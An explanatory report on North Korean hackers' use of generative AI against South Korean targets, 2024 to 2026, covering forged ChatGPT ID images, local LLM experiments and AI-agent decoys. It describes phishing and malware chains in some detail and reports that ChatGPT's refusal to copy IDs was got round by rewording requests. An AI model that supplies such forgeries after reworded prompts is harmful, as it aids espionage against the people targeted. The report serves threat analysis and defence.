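# South Korean intelligence and security firms on North Korean hackers' use of generative AI

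## North Korea's hackers and the first South Korean warnings about AI, to 2024

North Korea runs one of the most active state hacking programmes in the world, and South Korea is its main target. Since January 2024, South Korean officials and security companies have published findings on how these hackers use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or code on request. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text and code; ChatGPT runs on one. The first finding was a brief remark by an intelligence official, and later ones included a forged military ID (2025) and AI tools on the hackers' own servers (2026). These findings are hard to judge without knowing roughly what the hackers could do before they had generative AI and how investigators connect an attack with a culprit.

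### The hackers and those who track them

Researchers attribute most of the known North Korean hacking groups to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main military intelligence agency. Kimsuky is the best-known espionage group. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), an advisory that South Korean agencies co-signed, says Kimsuky is part of the bureau and has run campaigns since at least 2012. Kimsuky's main task is to supply the regime with stolen data and political insight, which it gets largely from scholars, journalists and officials who work on North Korea. Lazarus is known mainly for stealing money, and Andariel for attacking military and defence targets.

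South Korean police described roughly this division of labour in April 2024, when they announced a case in which the groups had not kept to it. According to The Korea Times' *3 NK hacking groups execute concerted attack on 10 S. Korean defense* (2024), all three groups had broken into about ten South Korean defence firms over a year and a half. Lazarus took control of one firm's internal network and moved data from six computers to a cloud server abroad. Andariel got in with email passwords from a contractor that maintained another firm's systems, and Kimsuky downloaded technical data from a third firm's email server between April and July 2023. The firms did not notice the breaches until the police contacted them. The police could not establish the full damage because the communication logs had expired and traces of the leaks were gone.

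Cyber Daily's *North Korean hackers making increased use of AI tools* (2024) cites estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that North Korean hackers stole about $1.7 billion in 2022 and just under $1 billion in 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reported that in July 2023 the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency, described attempts by the hackers to seize more than ten million PCs through widely used login-security programs. These accounts of the thefts and the attempted seizures do not involve generative AI.

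Each South Korean organisation sees a different part of this activity. The NIS protects government networks, counts the attacks on them, and has undisclosed intelligence sources. The police investigate particular break-ins. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, takes reports of hacking and exchanges data with security companies. The two most relevant companies here are AhnLab, which makes the V3 antivirus program, and Genians, which sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR software watches what programs do on a customer's computer and flags suspicious sequences of actions. Both companies can analyse the malicious files that reach their customers and trace the connections those files make. In *Kimsuky APT 그룹의 Storm 작전과 BabyShark Family 연관 분석*, a Korean-language study of one Kimsuky campaign, Genians researchers 문, 박 and colleagues (2023) describe how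 the company found South Korean websites serving as bases for the attack and alerted KISA, which took countermeasures.

None of them normally sees the hacker's screen, and a fluent phishing email looks the same whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The companies also have products to sell, and the Genians study includes several pages on how well the firm's own product detects the attack. This commercial interest is a reason to read the general warnings with some caution, but not to doubt the technical findings, which other analysts can check against the published file fingerprints.

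### How a Kimsuky attack works

Kimsuky relies on spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a specific person or group to get them to open a harmful file or give up a password. 문 and colleagues reconstructed a typical campaign from September 2023.

1. The target, someone who works on North Korea, receives an email that appears to come from the Ministry of Unification and concerns a meeting with one of its senior officials. The sender's address differs from the ministry's real one only in its ending. In related attacks the first email was harmless, and the hackers sent the dangerous one only to people who replied.
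2. The attachment imitates the ministry's secure-mail page and asks for a password. Any entry works, even none. Behind the page is a compressed archive, of the same general kind as a ZIP file.
3. The archive holds two files. One is a genuine form for claiming a fee. The other looks like a ministry document but is a shortcut (LNK) file, a small Windows file that starts another program. Windows hides the last part of a file's name by default, so the disguise holds.
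4. When the target opens the shortcut, a real document about the ministry's work appears on the screen. This is the decoy, a harmless document that keeps the victim content while a hidden script runs unseen.
5. The script contacts a command-and-control server, the computer from which the attackers send instructions and receive stolen data. Here it was a South Korean website that they had misused. The script sends back details of the machine, its running programs and its downloads folder.
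6. The attackers study this and decide whether to go further. If they do, they install remote-control software. AhnLab, in its review of Kimsuky's attacks in 2023, found that they then added programs that record keystrokes and collect passwords saved in browsers.

The shortcut file was a fairly recent choice. In July 2022 Microsoft began to block macros, the small programs inside Office documents that hackers had long abused, and Check Point Research's *Chain Reaction* describes a general move to shortcut files that year. By January 2024 they were the main way into South Korean targets in the attacks that AhnLab detected, according to its *Threat Trend Report on APT Attacks (South Korea)*. AhnLab's *Attack Cases by the Kimsuky Group Impersonating Diplomats (PebbleDash, PrxClient)* describes spear phishing that still used shortcut files and decoys in 2026.

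An LLM would help most obviously with the first step. The FBI advisory lists clumsy English and North Korean phrasing among the signs of a Kimsuky email, and a good LLM can remove both. The later steps mostly relied on scripts that the group had reused for years.

### Attribution

Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, rests on many small technical and contextual resemblances. In the 2023 campaign, 문 and colleagues examined the decoys' metadata, which records how, when and with what software a file was made. Some of the decoys had last been saved under the account name "Leopard". The same name, along with "Storm", "Coyote" and "puma", appeared in malicious documents from earlier attacks. The scripts also repeated old code, and the servers used the same file name patterns. A 2022 email that posed as a KISA warning contained a linguistic clue. It used *bongsa*, the North Korean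 term for "service", where a South Korean would have written the English loanword.

AhnLab followed Kimsuky for 17 months and reached its conclusion on similar grounds. Its *Operation Covert Stalker* (2023) cites shared strings of text, files signed with stolen certificates, the reuse of machines the group had already hacked, and links between malicious web addresses. The report opens with a notice that it contains many of its analysts' opinions, that other analysts may disagree, and that new evidence may change the findings. One clue for the police in the defence cases was that some of the attacks came from internet addresses in the Chinese city of Shenyang that hackers had used against South Korea's nuclear power operator in 2014, The Korea Times reported.

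Any one of these clues could mislead. Anyone can type a false name into a document or imitate North Korean spelling. Different groups also use the same tools. Kimsuky has used Amadey, a program sold on illegal forums, and Check Point Research found it in attacks by APT37, another North Korean group. But AhnLab found features specific to Kimsuky's version, which looks for South Korean antivirus products. The evidence becomes strong when unrelated clues agree over several years.

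Analysts' different code names for North Korean hacking groups add to the confusion. *An exploratory analysis of the DPRK cyber threat landscape* draws on more than 2,000 public reports to identify these names. Microsoft uses the name "Emerald Sleet" for the group that overlaps with Kimsuky, but a South Korean government advisory of August 2024 gives "Ruby Sleet" as an industry name for Kimsuky. It is therefore usually safer to attribute an attack to North Korea than to one of its groups. Determining whether the attackers used AI is harder still, because the usual clues identify people and equipment and are little help in showing how a text was written.

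### The briefing of January 2024

The first warning was about attackers in general. In December 2023, the science ministry and KISA, working with AhnLab, Genians and others, predicted more attacks using generative AI in the coming year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Generative AI Security Threats Next Year*.

On 24 January 2024 a senior NIS official told reporters that the agency had confirmed that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to "search for hacking targets and search for technologies needed for hacking". The official said that North Korea had not used it in actual cyberwarfare. Both statements appear in *N. Korea attempts to use generative AI for hacking attacks*, a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times.

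Other newspapers reported the second statement slightly differently. According to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Enhances Hacking Capabilities*, AI "does not appear" to have played a part in operations yet but could do so at any time. The Korea Herald's *Seoul's spy agency accuses China of major cyber attacks* (2024) reports no known instance of AI being used in an attack. These versions are more careful, because an agency that cannot see how an email was written can hardly rule out AI. Cyber Daily, however, added that the NIS had observed AI in phishing attempts, a claim that does not appear in the Yonhap report it drew on. None of these accounts explains how the NIS got its information.

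At the same briefing, the NIS said it had detected an average of 1.62 million attempts a day to attack the public sector in 2023, a figure writers have quoted ever since. That was 36 percent more than the year before, and the agency attributed 80 percent of the attempts, or about 1.3 million a day, to North Korea. The average for the first half of 2023 had been 1.37 million, with about 70 percent attributed to North Korea. If the agency counted the same way throughout, the second half must have averaged close to 1.9 million.

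The count covers attempts by state-backed and international hacking groups that the NIS detected. It excludes the private sector, where the number is much higher according to The Asia Business Daily, and it does not show how many attempts succeeded. Most were presumably automated probes, though the press accounts do not include the agency's definition of an attempt. When the NIS weighted attacks by severity, based on damage, importance and method, North Korea's share fell to 68 percent and China's rose from 5 to 21 percent. The count does not separate attacks by the tools used, so it provides no evidence about the use of AI.

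The list of thefts is better evidence of the hackers' ability. Over four years North Korea had attacked defence companies in at least 25 countries, including Russia. Aviation accounted for 25 percent of the targets, tanks for 17, satellites for 16 and naval vessels for 11. The hackers also followed Kim Jong-un's priorities closely. They targeted South Korean farming and fisheries institutes early in 2023, when he wanted food shortages solved, then shipbuilders in August and September, after he had called for a stronger navy. In October, when he asked for more drones, they stole blueprints from drone makers.

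### Stronger claims, and the evidence for them

Three weeks after the briefing, companies that could see how the hackers were using LLMs published evidence of it. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), based on joint work with OpenAI, reports that Emerald Sleet used LLMs to find think tanks and experts on North Korea, read up on publicly known software flaws, get help with basic scripts, and draft text that was probably meant for spear phishing. The first two uses match what the NIS had described. The last goes further, or at least shows how little separates preparing an attack from carrying one out.

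Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the LLMs it monitored, and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of existing tools. Both companies sell the technology and so had an interest in that conclusion, which applied to the models of the time. But they could also examine the accounts themselves, so their description of how the hackers used the models is the best evidence from this period.

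A July 2024 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* went much further. In *AI and Cybersecurity in Digital Warfare on the Korean Peninsula*, Eom (2024) wrote that North Korea used AI for "mass malware creation and sophisticated phishing attacks", and that this dramatically cut the time and effort its operations needed. The article's only evidence on AI is Microsoft's report, which does not support these claims. The report describes hackers using AI for basic scripting and troubleshooting, and does not mention mass-produced malware. It also describes them drafting content for likely use in phishing, not automatically generating phishing pages as Eom claimed. Neither source measures time saved. The article also discusses the 1.62 million daily attempts together with ChatGPT, as if ChatGPT explained them. AI plausibly made phishing somewhat easier, but the rest of the claim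 went beyond the evidence.

In August 2024 the NIS, prosecutors, police and military issued a warning about thefts from construction and machinery firms, 국가정보원's *북한 해킹조직의 건설ᆞ기계 분야 기술절취 주의* (2024). In January, Kimsuky hid malware in a security program that visitors to a construction association's website had to install, and signed it with a stolen certificate so that some antivirus products would let it pass. In April, Andariel exploited a flaw in the update process of a South Korean VPN product. Both operations took skill and preparation, and the warning attributes no part of either to AI.

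In mid-2024 an NIS official told the Korean publication Digital Daily that there were also "trends indicating efforts to develop their own generative AI", as quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. If North Korea had its own model, OpenAI and Microsoft could not monitor how hackers used it or close their accounts. But the official gave no details, and trying to build a model is far from having a useful one. A programmer who had studied in Pyongyang before defecting told NK Insider that the country had the talent, but that internet access, foreign contacts and powerful hardware would be a problem. 윤 (2025), a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, similarly argues that North Korea is developing AI deliberately but is short of data because its network is closed, and also lacks energy and hardware.

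Official forecasts had become firmer by the end of the year. *사이버 위협 전망* (2025) listed attackers' full-scale use of generative AI first among its four predictions for 2025. In December, The Korea Times (2024) reported that the science ministry's annual report warned that people would struggle to tell sophisticated AI-made content from the real thing.

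## The forged military ID, July to September 2025

On 17 July 2025, researchers at the Genians Security Center, the research arm of Genians, detected a spear-phishing email that asked the recipient to review a draft ID card for civilian employees of the South Korean military. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had generated the attackers' picture of such a card. They published the case in *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), dated 15 September.

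Genians called the picture a deepfake. The word came into use around 2017 for videos with celebrities' faces superimposed on them, but people now use it for almost any image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass as real. The ID card is a deepfake only in this broad sense, because it is a still picture, apparently modelled on images available online, and not a video imitating a known person.

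### How the attack worked

The sender's address imitated that of a South Korean military institution. Hwang (2025), in *North Korean hackers used AI to target South Korean military*, reports that it ended in ".mli.kr", while genuine defence addresses end in ".mil.kr". The email linked to a server in France, from which the recipient would download a ZIP archive. The archive's name combined the Korean for "government ID draft" with the recipient's real name. The archive contained a shortcut file with the same name, disguised as the draft.

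The shortcut contained a disguised command, which stored a meaningless string of 48 characters and then picked characters out by position. Counting from zero, number 7 is "p", number 17 is "o" and number 9 is "w", and the sequence goes on to spell "powershell", the name of a command tool built into Windows. A security program that only searches the file for that word will not find it. PowerShell then contacted a command-and-control server in South Korea and, as Genians reconstructed it, downloaded the picture of the ID card and a script.

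The picture opened on the screen while the script ran unseen. The script waited seven seconds, a common way to outlast automated test systems that watch a suspicious file only briefly. It then downloaded another package and installed it as a fake update for Hancom Office, a South Korean office suite. Every seven minutes, Windows ran the fake update, which was actually AutoIt, a legitimate program for automating tasks. AutoIt ran a scrambled script that sent the infected computer's name to the server. The attackers could then choose which machines to target and send them another script to steal documents or take remote control.

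Genians attributes only the picture in this sequence to AI, and this decoy appeared after the victim had opened the shortcut. The cover story, the lookalike address and their own name on the archive persuaded victims to open the shortcut.

In Genians' reconstruction, the forged ID image came from the attackers' server after the email. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Forged Military IDs Used in North Korean Phishing Attack* and The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* instead describe the forged images as attachments to the email. If that were right, the AI-made card would have helped to win the victim's trust.

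### The evidence for ChatGPT

The best evidence that ChatGPT made the picture is its metadata, which identified ChatGPT as the source. OpenAI adds origin information to ChatGPT images in a format called C2PA, which can record which tool created a file and when. Metadata can be altered, and OpenAI acknowledges that people can remove it. But the attackers had no obvious reason to add a false label, and most likely they left a real one in place because they did not check for it or did not care. Genians masked part of the metadata in its report, so readers cannot verify it from the report alone.

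The researchers also ran the picture through TruthScan, a deepfake detection service, which rated it a deepfake with 98% probability. In a press release on 16 September, Genians (2025) presented this score as confirmation that AI had generated the image. However, the score is one program's output for one picture, not a measured error rate. Interpreting it requires knowing how often TruthScan gives similar scores to cards made with ordinary editing software, and Genians provides no such figure. The score agrees with the metadata but would be weak evidence on its own.

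Genians had no record of what the attackers asked ChatGPT to do. ChatGPT refuses to copy official IDs but may respond differently to other wording. Genians' researchers got past the refusal by rewording the request, according to Lee's Bloomberg story *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (2025). Their experiment shows only that the attackers could have made the picture this way. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* reports only that the hackers "appear to have" avoided the restrictions. The Korea Daily, by contrast, reports that investigators traced how the hackers generated the photos, which Genians could not do.

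OpenAI could search its own records for the requests. It did not immediately respond when reporters asked for comment, according to Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), published that October, shows what a provider can learn from such records. It reports that the company had banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose operators sought help with malware, debugging and phishing.

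### The link to North Korea

The researchers attributed the attack by comparing it with earlier ones. On 2 June 2025, emails posing as security alerts from South Korean web portals were sent mainly to journalists, human rights activists and researchers who study North Korea. The link led to a fake security page with a box to tick, like those that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Genians' *Analysis of the threat case of kimsuky group using 'ClickFix' tactic* explains that ticking the box opened a window with instructions to paste a command into PowerShell and run it. This trick, which security researchers call ClickFix, helps attackers because victims start the malware themselves, without opening a suspicious attachment. The June command installed AutoIt under the same false Hancom name as in July, and the package came from the same South Korean server.

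In an attack on 11 February, the attackers instead posed as a South Korean research organisation for unification studies. They sent what looked like an article submission but was a ZIP archive containing a shortcut file. The script hid its commands by the same method of picking out characters. Two of its internal labels, "Start_juice" and the misspelt "Eextract_juice", also appear in the July script, which would be very unlikely if two programmers had worked independently.

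| | 11 February | 2 June | 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Article submission | Email security alert | Review of a draft ID card |
| What the victim had to do | Open a shortcut file | Paste and run a command | Open a shortcut file |
| Disguise of the installed program | Microsoft app store | Hancom Office update | Hancom Office update |
| Program that ran the hidden script | Python | AutoIt | AutoIt |
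| AI-made content that Genians reported | None | None | The ID picture |

The attackers already had the hiding method in February, and the server and the false update in June, which suggests that very little of the July operation depended on ChatGPT. They may have used AI in February or June without leaving a trace. Some of the related phishing emails in June advertised a new feature that would let AI manage the recipient's mail, but Genians did not find that the attackers had used AI themselves in that campaign.

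The hackers also made files look credible in other ways. On 17 June they sent one person a fake Hancom document resembling those the person regularly received from an acquaintance, and the recipient opened it with little suspicion. Genians found other decoys in the campaign, including a report on inflation and exchange rates in North Korea and a National Assembly report on the martial law affair under President Yoon Suk-yeol. Nobody has published success rates that would show whether an AI-made card worked better than such documents.

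The shared code and server are strong evidence that the same people, or people sharing tools, carried out all three attacks. Attributing the attacks to Kimsuky depends on older cases. ClickFix alone is weak evidence, because the security company Proofpoint had described it publicly in April 2024 and state-sponsored hackers from Iran and Russia have also used it. Genians connected other ClickFix attacks of early 2025 with BabyShark, a long-running Kimsuky campaign, partly because the servers displayed an identical version code. The scripts also contained the same ten-digit number, inserted throughout to break up recognisable words. In related attacks, the researchers found North Korean vocabulary, such as *raeil* for "tomorrow" instead of the South Korean *naeil*.

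For the June portal attack, however, the same analysis says only that Genians believed Kimsuky was responsible. The September report adds that many of its cases, including the forged ID, match traces from the group's earlier activity. It shows these matches in a diagram but does not list them individually. The attribution to Kimsuky is credible, but outsiders can check the links among the three attacks more easily than the link to the group.

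The report's description of the attacker changed between versions. The first English version, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1208*, attributed the attack "to the Kimsuky group". A later version on Genians' website has "the state-sponsored threat group" in the same place, and the page does not explain the change. The database also holds a machine-translated copy, Genians' *AI Deepfake-Based Forgery of South Korean Military Official ID Cards* (2025), which names Kimsuky throughout. Genians' press release and press reports from September also name the group. The file fingerprints and server addresses are the same in both versions, so the new wording does not look like a retraction.

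### Targets and results

Accounts differ on who received the July email. The Korea Times describes an attempted attack on a military-related organisation, and Hwang refers to undisclosed military agencies. Lee lists journalists, researchers and human rights activists, the same groups that Genians names as the main targets in June. Genians reports that the attackers impersonated a defence institution but does not identify the recipients.

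Genians disclosed no successful theft, and Lee reports that the number of victims was unclear. The company's press release goes somewhat further than its technical report, describing attachments that "deployed backdoors and extracted data", but it names no victim or stolen document. The quoted phrase probably describes what the malware was built to do.

Mun Chong-hyun, director of the Genians Security Center, drew broad conclusions from the case. In the Genians press release, he spoke of "new vectors of AI-driven attacks". According to Lee, he told reporters that attackers could use AI to plan attacks, develop malware and tools, and impersonate job recruiters. The forged card does not demonstrate any of these uses. Evidence for the wider trend had to come from other sources, such as Anthropic's August 2025 findings on North Korean IT workers.

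The case did change the public evidence. In January 2024 the NIS had said that North Korea had not used generative AI in actual cyberwarfare. Genians now had a file from a real attack with ChatGPT named in its metadata. The Korea Daily called it "one of the first confirmed cases" of AI-enabled identity fraud in the South, and it appears to be the first North Korean attack containing AI output that a South Korean company publicly documented in detail. It may be no coincidence that the output was an image, because ChatGPT labels the pictures it makes, while text copied from it into an email or a script carries no such metadata. Earlier uses of AI in attacks could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

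## AI tools on the hackers' own servers, March to September 2026

On 10 August 2026, Genians published findings from months of logs from the command-and-control servers of a Kimsuky campaign. The logs held much more information than the forged military ID, which was one picture with a label in its metadata. The operators had also used the servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and try out AI software, so the logs recorded the hackers' own work. A second study, published on 7 September, examined the documents that the same campaign showed its victims.

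Genians calls the campaign Operation GitPower. "Git" refers to GitHub and GitLab, websites where programmers store and share code, and "Power" recalls FlowerPower, a Kimsuky campaign disclosed in 2023. The attackers keep decoys and malicious scripts in accounts on these sites. Infected computers fetch the files and send back information about themselves. Many companies use the same sites for ordinary work, so the connections attract little notice. Fortinet, an American security company, had linked these attacks to North Korea in April (The Hacker News, 2026), but its account did not discuss the hackers' own use of AI.

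### Local models, document search and coding agents

OpenAI can search ChatGPT users' requests and close their accounts because the model runs on its computers. A local LLM runs on the user's own machine. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, and free programs run them without an internet connection. A hacker could give such a model a stolen document without any AI company knowing. However, models small enough for an ordinary computer are generally weaker than the best commercial ones.

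Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. The software typically cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them by meaning. When the user asks a question, it finds the closest passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model does not change, so RAG needs far less data and computing power than training.

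An AI coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then writes and runs code and creates files over several steps with little supervision. Programmers are its main users, but it can also produce a folder of invoices or official-looking notices.

### What the August logs contained

Genians found traces of three programs for running LLMs locally. One of them, Ollama, had left a pair of key files. Ollama creates these when it first starts, so someone had run the program, not just downloaded it. The keys do not show which model the operators chose or whether they asked it anything.

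GPT4All, a similar program, left more traces. Its folder contained a database that, according to Genians, appears when a user sets up the program's document search, a form of RAG. This is good evidence that the operators tried to connect documents to a model. They may have loaded stolen files or a few test pages; Genians does not identify the documents or report that the operators asked the model about them. Genians put this finding under a heading about "actual use" of RAG but later summarized it as a test of the method, which fits the evidence better.

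Msty, the third program, offers local models and commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in one window. The logs showed its installer and the component that runs local models, which appears after installation. The three programs do much the same job, so Genians' conclusion that the operators were comparing them is reasonable.

The operators had also collected libraries, or packages of ready-made code, for building AI into programs written in C#, a Microsoft programming language. One library runs an LLM inside another program. Others help a programmer build agents that search documents and carry out tasks in several steps, and two connect a program to OpenAI's commercial models. Genians considers this collection a strong sign that the operators were developing an AI tool for a specific purpose. That is plausible, since nobody needs these packages just to chat with a model, but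 Genians reports no finished tool. The operators kept the packages in a subfolder of the Pictures folder, which Genians suspects was an attempt to hide them, though it could just be untidiness.

Two archives contained versions of Whisper, OpenAI's publicly released speech recognition model, and the same folder held a Korean-language tutorial on extracting text from audio files. The operators evidently wanted to learn how to transcribe recordings, but Genians does not report that they transcribed any.

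Other saved web pages, mostly from Korean blogs and forums, explained how to run an LLM from C# or train a program to classify images. Genians considers these tutorials the strongest evidence that the operators had got as far as "researching and acquiring the knowledge needed to integrate existing AI" into attacks. It found no sign that they were training a model. The logs contained neither the large datasets needed for training nor the resulting model files. In 2024 an NIS official spoke of efforts to develop a North Korean generative AI. The logs contain no evidence of this, although another North Korean organisation could be doing such work.

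The traces of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, come closest to showing that the hackers used AI in an actual attack. They appear in logs associated with a GitHub account in the campaign Fortinet had described. An operator edited a text file in Cursor, then opened the resulting PDF in a browser to check it. The file's name referred to Pump.fun, a cryptocurrency platform, and to defence against AI attacks. The operator also opened what looked like a marketing contract on the same theme. But Cursor also works as an ordinary editor, so the logs do not prove that its AI wrote the text.

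Another South Korean company found signs of generative AI in Kimsuky's malware. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, published on 20 August, describes a browser extension that steals Gmail data. The researchers inferred the use of AI from the detailed Korean comments, debugging messages and emoji throughout its code. An inference from style is weaker evidence than a record of a program running, but this one comes from a separate investigation.

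Command-and-control servers also receive data from victims, so the logs could describe a victim's computer. The Cursor logs fairly clearly describe an operator's. While using Cursor, the operator copied a record of malware uploading details of an infected computer, which Genians matched to a test of the campaign's own data-collection script. The logs also include keystrokes, copied text and window titles, which spyware collects, so the operators may have recorded themselves while testing their own tools. Genians does not explain how it obtained the logs or make clear whether the local AI programs were on the same computer as Cursor.

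### Questions for ChatGPT

The operators still used outside services. One of them typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting function in Microsoft's security software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. When Genians repeated the translation, it got exactly the English text in the log. The company suggests the operator may have expected better answers in English. Search records on the server showed the same habit of translating questions before putting them to ChatGPT.

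Some of the questions in those records were basic, such as where to find people who use Bitcoin and how hackers use malicious documents in attacks. They are consistent with people still learning, or at least with a group whose members vary in skill. The questions also passed through two American companies, an exposure that a local model avoids. The hackers had therefore only partly moved to local AI, and much of their use of it may still have been experimental.

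A longer text was a request to check some material for cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail passwords or records of website registrations. It ended with a polite request not to do the job carelessly. The text reads like an instruction to a chatbot, but Genians found no record that the operator had submitted it to one.

### Clues to the operators

These private texts also contain the best clue to the operators' background. The log recorded the Korean typing as Latin letters, which Genians converted back using the standard South Korean keyboard layout. The recovered text has *rochul* for "exposure" and *riryeok* for "history", where a South Korean would write *nochul* and *iryeok*. The typist kept these spellings even after going back to make corrections, so Genians treats them as habits rather than typing errors. An attacker also has less reason to fake such spellings in a question to a translation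 program than in a decoy.

Genians is more cautious about the other clues. The computer's manufacturer appears in the logs as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of tablets and smartphones that is not known as a PC maker in South Korea. Genians warns that this alone cannot establish who made the machine or where it was used. It also considers Astrill inconclusive on its own, though North Korean IT workers often use the service to disguise their internet connections. The operators had a tool for making malicious shortcut files, but anyone could download it, so Genians considers it of little value for identifying them.

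Spelling can suggest that hackers are North Korean, but not which group they belong to. Genians attributes this activity to Kimsuky based on technique. The attackers disguised later-stage malware as text documents and restored it by the same method as in a campaign that Genians described in February 2024 and had attributed to Kimsuky. The scripts' structure also resembles that of FlowerPower. The case for Kimsuky is reasonably good, but it depends on the earlier attributions being right.

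### Findings and forecasts

Genians projects three uses for the tools in the logs, though it did not observe any of them in operation. The group could use RAG to pick out valuable information from large quantities of stolen documents, speech recognition to make stolen recordings searchable, and the agent libraries to add AI to its own malware. The first use would matter most for an espionage group, which has to read what it steals, and Genians notes that RAG could ease this bottleneck.

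The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* suggests that Genians concluded Kimsuky had used a local LLM to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks, but the technical report contains no such finding. An (2026), in *North Korean Hacker Kim Sukki Launches AI-Powered Attack… Analysis by GENIANS, INC*, is closer to the report despite the headline, describing the setup as an attempt to automate such work. An adds that North Korean hackers had previously been seen using AI mostly to prepare attacks, for instance by forging images and voices or writing phishing lures. The August evidence extends that preparation to software development and perhaps to handling stolen data.

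### Decoys made in batches

Kimsuky had long reused stolen documents as decoys. Genians reports that since 2026 the group has also repeatedly used documents made with generative AI. Its August report describes two English-language PDFs whose metadata named a programming library that creates Word documents automatically. Their creation times were 5:00:04 a.m. on 11 March 2026 and 5:00:44 a.m. on 24 March. Each file's modification time matched its creation time, so there was no sign of later editing.

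Two documents were created almost two weeks apart but at times of day within 40 seconds of each other, which suggests a scheduled program. Such a program need not involve AI, since people used the same library to fill in templates long before ChatGPT. Genians also pointed to the decoys' uniform layouts and to emoji in the headings of an investment document, which are rare in financial material. In its next report, the company acknowledged that it had until then inferred the use of AI only from writing style and document structure.

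The next report, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026), has firmer evidence. It covers 13 malicious shortcut files that the company collected between 11 and 19 August. Their names referred to insurance premiums, interest payments, government loans and instructions for shops, whereas Kimsuky's earlier decoys had mostly concerned diplomacy, security and academic work. The researchers downloaded 29 decoys from the campaign's GitHub accounts, but only 11 were different documents, and the rest were copies under random names. The 11 fall into four sets based on their metadata.

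| Software named in the metadata | Documents | Creation time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | 4 PDFs | 16 August, all at 03:00:00 |
| Chrome, running without a visible window | 4 PDFs | 10 August, within about 18 minutes |
| Microsoft Excel | 2 spreadsheets | 18 August, about two minutes apart |
| Adobe Illustrator | 1 PDF | 3 April |

opencode is a free AI coding agent. Ordinary office software would not normally put that name in a document, so, like the ChatGPT label on the forged ID, it is probably a genuine trace that nobody removed. It does not reveal which LLM did the writing, because opencode can work with commercial models or local ones. According to The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026), Genians called this its first detection of Kimsuky using AI coding agents in attacks.

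The text of the opencode documents supports the metadata. One offered companies loans of up to 100 million won at a fixed 2.0 percent, followed by a bracketed note that the figure was temporary. Similar notes appeared beside a payment date and a grace period, and the label occurred up to nine times in the documents the attackers sent out. Genians explains the notes as placeholders that the model added for details it lacked and that nobody filled in.

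The evidence that AI was used to produce the Chrome documents is weaker. Some of them share more than 80 percent of their text, with "interest payment" in one replaced by "automatic insurance premium transfer" in another. An LLM could have produced them as web pages that the browser converted to PDFs, as Genians believes, but a simple template and a short script would give the same result.

The timestamps suggest fast work. Four documents on different subjects are stamped with the same second, exactly noon in Korea, which suggests a single automated run. The script may have inserted that round time, in which case it does not show when the run took place. Genians says AI is making the group's decoy production faster and more varied, but it gives no figure for how long the hackers used to spend on a decoy, so the time saved is unknown. The 18 duplicates suggest that the group was not trying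 to give every target a new document.

The hackers took little care. Besides the temporary figures, three of the 13 shortcut files lacked the instruction to download their decoy, so the victim saw only an error document. One of the three had the Korean word for "renewal" misspelt in its name, which looks like a person's typing mistake. Genians saw signs of improvement in the Chrome documents, which are more polished and contain no leftover notes. But their timestamps are six days earlier than those of the opencode batch.

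Sloppiness may have harmed the attackers' campaign less than it seems. The three files with no decoy still installed the malware, because the victim had already opened the shortcut before any document was due to appear. An odd document or an error message could still make someone suspicious enough to call the IT department, but neither report has victim figures showing how often this happened.

### The way in

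Genians concluded in August that the initial access methods differed little from Kimsuky's established tactics, and in September that the intrusion chain was identical to the one known from GitPower. A victim still had to open a disguised shortcut file. The 13 files from August had the same false description of their type, size and date as the earlier ones. Some files now checked for analysts' tools and stopped if they found any, and one used the text-sharing site Pastebin as a second source of instructions. Genians does not attribute these changes to AI. It recommends that defenders monitor what programs do instead of judging how convincing a document looks. The evidence supports this advice, though it also favours the EDR software that Genians sells.

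In October, Genians' next GitPower study, *Kimsuky’s Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia’s War*, described attacks on Ukrainian experts. It does not list AI among its key findings. The attackers relied on their older trick of opening with a harmless email, here a conference invitation or a request for comment. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that most of the attacks Genians observed failed.

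Other companies can check the malicious files against the fingerprints that Genians published, but the evidence for local LLMs, RAG and Cursor is in server logs that readers can see only in excerpts and screenshots. Reuters noted that the August findings could not be independently verified, in a story that Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*.

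## How Korean analysts weigh AI against existing skill, late 2025 to December 2026

By September 2026, Genians had good evidence that Kimsuky used AI to make decoys, in attacks that had otherwise hardly changed. Some analysts and officials conclude from such cases that AI mainly helps capable hackers work faster, while others emphasise how it helps people who write poor English or code badly. There are also forecasts that AI agents will soon carry out much of an attack themselves.

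### What the hackers could already do

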